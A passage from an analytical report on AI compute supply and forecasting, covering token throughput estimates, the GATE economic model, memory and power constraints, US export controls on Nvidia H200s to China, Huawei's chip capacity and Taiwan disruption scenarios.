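That evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running into a compute shortage, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views. In the table, a speed-up clearly above two would rule out a *ρ* of −1. Davidson accepts that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing during this period, so its experience doesn't show what happens when the supply stops growing.

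Outsiders can't examine the evidence in much detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People who expect a software-only acceleration can point out that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed to train a small test model, the same chips can train twice as many. Better researchers, human or AI, also waste fewer experiments on bad ideas. But neither advantage helps much if researchers have to test an idea on most of their company's chips to tell whether it works.

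Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some important innovations grow more valuable with scale, so they may look unimpressive in a small experiment or even make a small model worse. They conclude that limits on computing power could slow both the discovery of new algorithms and the gains from existing ones. But most of the gain in their reconstruction comes from one change of architecture, so the reconstruction is weak evidence about the many smaller improvements developers make each year.

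Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that growing compute inflates estimates of *r*, but expects the effect to be small. Those estimates are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company runs the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the gain with compute held fixed is 2.5-fold.

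A correction of this size can still change whether the estimate implies acceleration. If research inputs had grown 2.7-fold that year, the first figure would imply an *r* of about 1.2, above the threshold for acceleration, and the second would imply about 0.9, below it. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figure with compute held fixed. They could calculate it by training their newest methods at last year's scale, which would cost much less than training a new frontier model.

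## Estimating effects on prices, access and the economy

Effective compute measures what AI developers could do with their chips. To estimate the effect on prices, workers and the economy, a forecaster has to take several more steps:

| Step | What mainly decides the result |
|---|---|
| From chips to tokens | Memory, bandwidth, arithmetic speed, the size of the AI model and the length of the context |
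| From tokens to prices | Supply, demand and AI companies' profit margins |
| From prices to use | How well the AI works, customers' habits and regulation |
| From use to automated tasks | AI capabilities, and the equipment needed to act on AI's answers |
| From automated tasks to economic output | The tasks that people still have to do |

Hardware largely determines the number of tokens and affects their price through supply. It matters less at each later step.

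### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them for use in 72-GPU racks, and these provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and every user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

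The calculation uses the roofline approach, adjusted to fit 111 benchmark runs of a nearly identical model. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, partly because the bandwidth figure also accounts for delays between chips.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Users served at once, at 35 tokens per second |
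|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40, while a typical error in counting one type of chip is a factor of about 1.5. A forecaster who wants to know how many people AI can serve therefore needs to know how they will use it at least as much as the exact number of chips.

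### How many AI workers?

The compute forecast for AI 2027 gives an example of how the same chips can support very different numbers of AI workers. Dean imagined a specialised inference chip for 2027 with 60 times the silicon of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. He then calculated the results of two ways to run a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of these chips. A "copy" here means one running conversation or agent.

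- **Many slow copies.** Each chip stores all the parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for key-value caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip has to read 16 terabytes at every step, so each copy produces 45 tokens per second.
- **Few fast copies.** Ten chips share one set of parameters and run only ten copies. They read about 5.3 terabytes per step at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens per second.

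Dean equates 230 tokens per second with roughly 20 times the speed of human thought. On that basis, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Speed relative to human thought | 4 times | 120 times |
| People needed to think as much | 1.7 million | 120,000 |

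The same hardware could therefore count as anything from 1,000 to 1.7 million workers. The slow copies are better for work that divides easily, such as answering customers' questions. But if each step of a project depends on the one before, a slow copy takes 30 times as long as a fast one, and adding more slow copies doesn't help. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell makes the related point that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results.

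Both of Dean's figures are optimistic. At 4 bits per number, the model he describes would need a cache of about 250 gigabytes per copy, but he allows 25, which implies tenfold compression. Without that compression, the chips could run only 44,000 slow copies. Dean also considers only memory, but 440 copies at 45 tokens per second would use all of the chip's theoretical 4-bit arithmetic speed. At 65% of that speed, each copy would produce about 29 tokens per second. The fast copies have only 3 microseconds for each of the model's 250 layers, so they would need extremely fast links between the ten chips.

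Newer estimates start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, since it limits chip production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalents factories could build. In Epoch AI's full estimate, these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with cheaper ones. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so the agents in the first range could work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour jobs. Delays in building data centres could push this capacity past 2027.

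The
 choice of method affects estimates even more than the hardware does. In a 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, Epoch AI also divided the company's computing power by that of a human brain, which it put at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This gave about 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than its main method gave.

An agent can use as many tokens as an employee without being able to do the employee's work, so none of these figures is a forecast of lost jobs. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI researchers gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own organisation, and that none met the standard they expect of an employee.

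### Is demand outgrowing supply?

To estimate demand for tokens, Epoch AI started with some of the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at rates between these two, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

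Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. Google's token traffic and one estimate of the worldwide total have both been growing about tenfold a year. Li later measured 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity, which would still be less than half the growth in traffic.

If these trends continue, demand will overtake supply, but the date is very uncertain. Treating both sets of figures as describing the same moment gives these results:

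| Demand (tokens per second) | Length of input | When demand passes supply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 128,000 tokens | Already 8 times supply |
| 4 billion | 25,000 tokens | After 5 months |
| 200 million | 8,000 tokens | After more than 4 years |

The supply figures include only Blackwell chips, so the real dates would be somewhat later. The demand trend is weak evidence about large models, because much of the growth in tokens may come from small, cheap ones.

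Prices and usage limits offer more direct evidence of a shortage. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim, describes developers who interpreted usage limits and the blocking of third-party tools as signs of the same shortage.

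Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had nevertheless fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If profit margins stay the same and chip rents rise 30% in a year, a 13-fold fall in cost means each result takes about one-seventeenth as much chip time. Customers satisfied with last year's quality can therefore pay far less even during a shortage, while those who need the newest models may pay more. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models and companies to reserve the largest ones for valuable work such as coding.

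The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that the shortage will give AI companies lasting power over prices. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. He expects more data centres and more efficient models to turn tokens into a low-margin commodity. Memory and packaging shortages in late 2026 suggest that supply was still tight, but Evans's argument exposes a weakness in the tenfold trend. Coding agents spread very quickly among software engineers, and other professions may adopt AI more slowly.

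### How a few companies could use most of the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, according to Epoch AI. The total is probably still under half with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included. Google and Meta also own part of the rest, which they use for things such as recommending content and, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. Other uses probably include generating images and running open models.

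OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI projects these rates forward for two companies that together start with 20% of the world's total and grow as fast as OpenAI. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. Everyone else's computing power would grow more than 11-fold in the first two and a half years, but by only about 30% in the fifth year.

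The two companies can afford a larger share because their revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure. That spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

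The trend that Epoch AI extrapolates can't continue for long. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that point, a forecast of one company's computing power would depend much more on the supply of wafers and memory.

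### GATE: an economy that invests in its own automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* puts the whole sequence from chips to economic output into one model. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. The model then repeats a cycle:

1. **Investment becomes compute.** Spending buys chips and improves hardware and software.
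2. **Compute becomes automation.** Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task, and inference determines how many digital workers do each one.
3. **Automation raises output.** The planner invests part of the extra output in more compute.

In the model, better hardware improves only newly bought chips, but better software also improves those already in use. If the world has 100 units of computing power and is about to buy another 50, doubling hardware efficiency raises the total from 150 to 200, while doubling software efficiency raises it to 300. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considers this distinction one of its strengths and expects the model's treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark for detailed economic models of AI.

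**Supply limits in GATE.** The model represents bottlenecks in chip production by making chips more expensive when the planner buys them quickly:

**average price ÷ normal price = ((1 + *ag*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ*ag*)**

Here *g* is the year's new computing power as a share of the existing stock, *a* sets how strongly growth affects the price, and *χ* sets how steeply the price rises. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, the price per chip is 1.6 times normal when the year's additions equal half the existing stock, 2.3 times when they equal the whole stock, and 4.3 times when they equal twice the stock.

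The model also retires about 30% of computing power each year and sets an upper limit based on how much heat the Earth can safely release. It has no separate terms for wafers, packaging, memory or bandwidth, so more money always buys more chips. In a real shortage of one component, more money may buy almost no additional chips for a year or two. Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute can't represent the communication delays between chips that limit very large training runs.

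In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. As an invented example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks with a training run of up to 10³⁰ FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase then automates another 15% of tasks. A threefold error in the hardware forecast would change the automated share by only about 7 percentage points. Lowering the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³³ would change it far more.

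**Output in GATE.** Economic assumptions can matter just as much. GATE treats tasks as complements, which means that a shortage of one limits the value of the others. The following figures show how much the economy's effective labour grows if AI provides unlimited labour for the automated tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5:

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
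|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 10-fold |

At 90% automation, GATE's result changes tenfold depending on the assumption about what happens to workers. The model includes only two extreme assumptions and leaves out retraining, job searches and moving house.

### What critics say about GATE

GATE's default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were astonished by this figure. Epoch AI calls some of the results unrealistic, including one in which the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI. One reason is that the model lets software replace human labour in every task, although many tasks would also need robots. But the model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

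In another GATE simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate project. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world could be investing far too little in AI. But at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for 500 gigawatts of data centres, two and a half times what he thinks the world's EUV machines could support in 2030. Part of the $25 trillion would go on research and higher chip prices, but the figure is still a poor guide to how much investment the chip industry could absorb.

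Many economists object more to the later steps. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* contrasts the optimists' forecasts with a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In their model, AI raises output by about 4% by 2040, and explosive growth might not be detectable until after 2100. They expect "weak links", tasks that remain hard to automate, to hold back the rest of the economy.

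GATE has weak links too, but its planner automates a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. Real companies first have to reorganize their work, persuade customers and comply with regulations. Epoch AI replies that a modeller can keep adding bottlenecks until the model produces whatever answer seems reasonable. That is a fair warning, but leaving out known delays also biases the results toward faster automation. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study general patterns and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

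The clearest effects so far have come from building data centres, which can happen without AI automating any jobs. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said that AI now did work they would once have given to a colleague or contractor. Buying more chips would directly raise investment but wouldn't necessarily change how employers organise work.

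### Dearer memory for phones and computers

The companies that make HBM also make the ordinary memory chips used in phones and computers. A typical industry figure is that a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. At that ratio, the 288 gigabytes on one Nvidia B300 use capacity that could have made 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

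SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, which gives an idea of how far prices had risen. Customers were paying five times the company's operating costs, although the figure covers both HBM and ordinary memory. The whole market for this type of memory is expected to grow only about 25% in 2027, so phone and computer makers will probably keep paying high prices.

Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. If the price of memory rises from $3 to $10 per gigabyte, a $300 phone with 8 gigabytes costs $56 more to make, or 19% of its price. A $1,200 phone with 12 gigabytes costs $84 more, or 7%. Manufacturers can raise prices, accept lower profits or put less memory in the device.

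AI agents may make the shortage worse. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models. Operators keep large caches for agents and store some of them in ordinary server memory, which competes directly with phones and computers for supply.

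### From chips to electricity

Chip supply can also be used to estimate how much electricity AI consumes, which few companies disclose. In 2025, the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao started from TSMC's packaging capacity and converted it into chips and the chips into power. The following example applies the same idea to the 560,000 packaging wafers that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2025. The other inputs are round numbers:

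| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 560,000 wafers × 15 packages × 95% yield | 8 million chips |
| × 1,000 watts per chip | 8 gigawatts |
| × 1.4 for the rest of the server | 11 gigawatts |
| × 1.25 for cooling and electrical losses | 14 gigawatts |
| × 65% average load × 8,760 hours | 80 terawatt-hours a year |

The average load is the weakest input, because packaging data don't measure how heavily the chips are used. A load of 50% would give 61 terawatt-hours, and 80% would give 98. The method also assumes that operators install every chip promptly.

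Another problem with estimates based on computing power is that newer chips need less electricity for the same arithmetic. Dean expected the electrical power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027. In his forecast, the world's AI computing power grows 5.6-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, but its electricity demand grows only about fourfold, from 15 to 62 gigawatts.

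Forecasters disagree even about current power demand. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would need 15 gigawatts at Dean's 2025 figure of 0.75 kilowatts each, or 22 gigawatts at the roughly 1.1 kilowatts each that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Europe 2031 starts its forecast from about 30 gigawatts.

The International Energy Agency also considers whether data centres can connect to the grid. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that, under governments' stated policies, electricity use by all data centres will roughly double, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or 386 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 44 gigawatts. At a 65% load, that would supply about 68 gigawatts of additional AI capacity, a quarter of what the AI Futures Project's forecast requires.

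The agency lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment as limits on growth, alongside packaging and memory. If the grid is the tighter limit, some chips will sit in warehouses, and an estimate based on packaging will overstate how much electricity AI uses.

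## Modelling export controls and supply disruptions

Policy analysts use the same supply models to estimate the effects of an export rule or a factory stoppage. They restrict one input and recalculate how many chips the industry can make. They often start with the inputs that have the fewest suppliers.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

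**HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)**

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for a market with a single supplier and 1,000 for one with ten equal suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. American antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each stage of the AI supply chain. TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging, which contributes 8,100 points (0.9² × 10,000). The other packaging companies can add at most 100 points, if one of them has the entire remaining 10%. Akimitsu leaves them out, so the published figure is a lower bound.

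| Input | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |

Memory's index is about half of packaging's, yet memory was the scarcer input in 2026. The index doesn't measure demand, spare capacity or the time it takes to replace a supplier. Other companies can take over some of TSMC's packaging work, and new packaging equipment can arrive within a year, but a memory factory takes about two years to build.

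Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same score, but gallium would be much easier to replace because existing refineries could recover more of it. No comparable option exists for EUV machines. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if refiners installed the recovery equipment.

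The result also depends on whether the analyst counts companies or countries. If Samsung and Micron split the rest of the HBM market equally, the two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 78% of the market. Grouping companies by home country then raises the index to about 6,600.

Price rises are also a poor measure of the danger. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only about 1%, but a manufacturer that can't get the input at all can't make the chip. Akimitsu therefore argues that the main threat from a concentrated supply of chip materials is a cut-off.

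### The H200 capacity condition

In January 2026, the United States eased its controls on Nvidia's H200. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about 15,800 and 4,800. An exporter has to meet three conditions on supply:

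- **Orders.** The exports must not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's own advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- **Foundry capacity.** They must not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- **Volume.** The total TPP exported to China must be at most half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch.

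The component model can test the first two. Take the earlier example of one quarter's supply, in which memory limited the industry to 1.65 million two-die accelerators. Suppose Nvidia also makes 600,000 H200s that quarter. Each has one die and 141 gigabytes of memory, and a packaging wafer holds 30 of them. With the same yields as before, the result is:

| | Used by 600,000 H200s | Two-die chips possible without the H200s | With the H200s |
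|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 15,000 wafers | 2.39 million | 2.09 million |
| Packaging | 21,000 wafers | 2.14 million | 1.84 million |
| Memory | 89 million gigabytes | 1.65 million | 1.36 million |

Production of the newer chip falls by about 290,000, or 18%, entirely because memory is short. Nvidia could still show that it had diverted no foundry capacity, since logic wafers and packaging were left over. The condition on orders would cover the loss if the missing chips were Nvidia's own. But if Google or AMD lost the memory, neither condition would clearly apply, because one covers only the exporter's orders and the other covers only foundries.

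A regulator would also need to know when Nvidia made the chips. The roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 had already used their wafers and memory, so exporting them took no new capacity. New H200s compete for manufacturing capacity mainly with Blackwell, which uses a similar process. They compete less directly with Rubin, which needs 3 nm wafers and newer memory, although suppliers can convert some of their equipment.

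The volume condition is easier to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s in 2026. Under the rule, Nvidia would first have to ship 6 million to American customers. By October 2025 it had shipped only 4 million Hopper chips of all kinds outside China, so the export cap was probably well below 2 million.

It is unclear how carefully officials checked any of this. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals.

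### Beijing's import limits

China's government limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies more than the American conditions did. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, each reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips. But according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) put the number of chips waiting in Hong Kong in November at about 600,000.

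Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the average price Epoch AI used for H100s and H200s, that is about 94,000 chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, then said that shipments had stopped, without explaining why. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. A forecaster who modelled only the American licences could have expected up to a million H200s in China.

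Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but a new American rule restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. This threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. A forecast of China's usable computing power therefore has to cover chips rented abroad as well as those inside the country.

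### How many chips can China make?

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Outsiders don't know the yield of Chinese factories or how many finished dies and memory stacks companies have in storage. Memory became especially important in December 2024, when the United States restricted exports of HBM to China. After that, Chinese chip designers could still use stockpiled, domestically made or smuggled memory.

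An invented example shows how yield and stockpiles interact. A chip designer gets 30,000 logic wafers a year, with 60 dies on each. Every chip needs two working dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM. The designer has stockpiled 50 million gigabytes of HBM and can buy another 10 million a year from domestic suppliers.

| Chips produced | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of dies work | 270,000 | 270,000 | 85,000 | 625,000 |
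| 60% of dies work | 469,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 625,000 |

Doubling the yield brings production forward but doesn't increase the three-year total, because memory limits that total. In both cases, an analyst who extrapolated from the high production in 2025 would miss the later collapse in output and the severe shortage it causes.

Epoch AI expects such a shortage. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

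By 2028, weaker processors would hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. Huawei is limited to manufacturing processes in the 5–7 nm class. It plans to stack logic circuits vertically to fit more transistors into the same area, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip with this design until 2030.

Comparisons of single chips or systems make the gap look much smaller. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's Ascend 910C only about threefold behind Nvidia's B200 in FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that links 384 of these chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack. With over five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, Huawei's system does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the rack, but each system takes far more chips from a scarce supply.

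### Checking the estimates at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to work out when each building opened at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The signs it looks for are finished cooling towers, parked cars and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in an image. It then estimates computing power from cooling capacity, company statements and the chips available at the time.

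The site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI compares it with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which has about 1.1 million according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 18% |
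| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, the same ratio that Europe 2031's national figures imply. It also costs about 2.5 times as much for the same computing capacity. The gap in size should widen a little. Epoch AI projects 104,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by the end of 2026 and 1.8 million at Colossus 2 in early 2027, which would make Horinger less than 6% of the size of Colossus 2.

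The site is less useful for estimating how many chips Huawei makes. At the speed implied by SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix, 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, or more if many of the chips are older 910Bs. That would be an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, but half of the US government's estimate. The government's lower figure looks doubtful because Huawei also sells chips to other companies, but Huawei could have made some of Horinger's chips before or after 2025. Epoch AI also had to infer how full the buildings are. It assumes that 76% of the racks in the next building are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district.

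### Do the controls slow China down?

The argument that they do rests on how far China's chip production falls short. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It also estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Even the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than seven times the arithmetic capacity of Horinger.

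Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how companies in China increasingly have to buy local chips, which gives Huawei customers while its products are still behind. The newsletter Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip factories with more combined capacity than comparable lines at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

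More logic factories won't help much while memory is the limit, as in the example above. Epoch AI's projection for HBM is better evidence for the critics, because it implies that Huawei's supply will grow more than six times as fast as Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028. But after allowing for Nvidia's faster processors, the computing power of Huawei's output would grow only about twice as fast as Nvidia's.

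The controls may also have encouraged more efficient software, with DeepSeek as the usual example. But DeepSeek published its methods, and most of them are also useful on unrestricted chips, so American developers with far more chips could adopt them. Better software can therefore let China do more with its hardware without narrowing the gap with the United States.

Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s complicates both arguments. It suggests that easing the controls doesn't end China's drive for self-sufficiency, though that drive may be a response to earlier controls. It also means China accepted a large short-term loss of computing power to protect demand for its own chips. Over one or two years, the lost imports almost certainly outweigh any extra domestic production. The balance could be different by the early 2030s, depending mainly on Chinese memory and manufacturing equipment.

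### A stoppage in Taiwan

Taiwan makes 92% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to Akimitsu. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop most of that production, and the effect on AI would depend heavily on how long recovery took.

The earlier projection of chip sales provides a baseline: 53 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026 and another 83 million sold in 2027. The following scenarios assume that the whole loss falls in 2027 and that factories elsewhere can't make up for it:

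| Scenario for 2027 | Chips sold (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 83 | 136 | 2.6-fold |
| Three-month stop, then nine months of steady recovery | 35 | 88 | 1.7-fold |
| Full-year stop | 7 | 60 | 1.1-fold |

Existing chips outside Taiwan would keep working, so the world would still have more AI computing power at the end of the year than at the start. The main effects would be slower growth, higher rents and less capacity for experiments. An estimate of lost GDP or chip sales alone would not distinguish new chips from the existing stock.

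Some of the loss might also be temporary. In the component example, memory limits production, and TSMC could package about 490,000 more chips a quarter if it had enough memory. If Taiwan's factories stopped for one quarter and reopened undamaged, memory companies elsewhere could stockpile enough HBM for 1.65 million chips during the stoppage. TSMC could then use its spare packaging capacity to make up the loss in about ten months.

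If factories were destroyed, chipmakers would have to build new ones, and Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. ASML could make only about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, so replacing Taiwan's machines would use up deliveries that other chipmakers had planned for expansion. These scenarios leave out damage to power grids, shipping and trade between the United States and China, any of which could delay data centres even where chips were available.

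### Forecasting how shocks spread between firms

Component models follow physical inputs, while other models learn from past financial results how trouble at one company affects others. In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) built a network of 15,186 companies linked by supply, ownership and headquarters location. They combined company accounts from 2010 to 2024 with data on trade, natural disasters and political and economic events in each country.

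The model first summarises each company's condition in a quarter. It then adjusts that summary using the condition of connected companies, with separate weights for suppliers, customers and owners. A second adjustment uses the previous quarter's results, so trouble at a supplier's supplier affects the summary after a delay. Finally, the model predicts changes in revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters ahead.

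Hur and Samtani tested it on 116 semiconductor companies over six quarters, from mid-2023 to the end of 2024:

| Average error in revenue (millions of dollars) | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without the network | 228 | 313 |
| Same method with a simple network | 246 | 295 |
| Network with separate types of link | 174 | 282 |

Adding the simple network made the one-quarter forecast worse, which suggests that the different kinds of link matter. The researchers ran each model only once and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. They measured average accuracy in ordinary quarters but haven't yet tested the model against particular disruptions.

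A chip designer could use the method to spot a small supplier getting into trouble in time to find a replacement. It is much less suitable for a Taiwan scenario, because nothing in the training period resembles a long stoppage at TSMC. It also predicts money instead of chips, and in a shortage a supplier's revenue can rise while its output falls. An analyst would therefore still need a component model to estimate the effect on computing power.

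## Checking hardware forecasts against what happened

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 can now be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales from January 2025 through June 2026.

### The AI 2027 forecast, line by line

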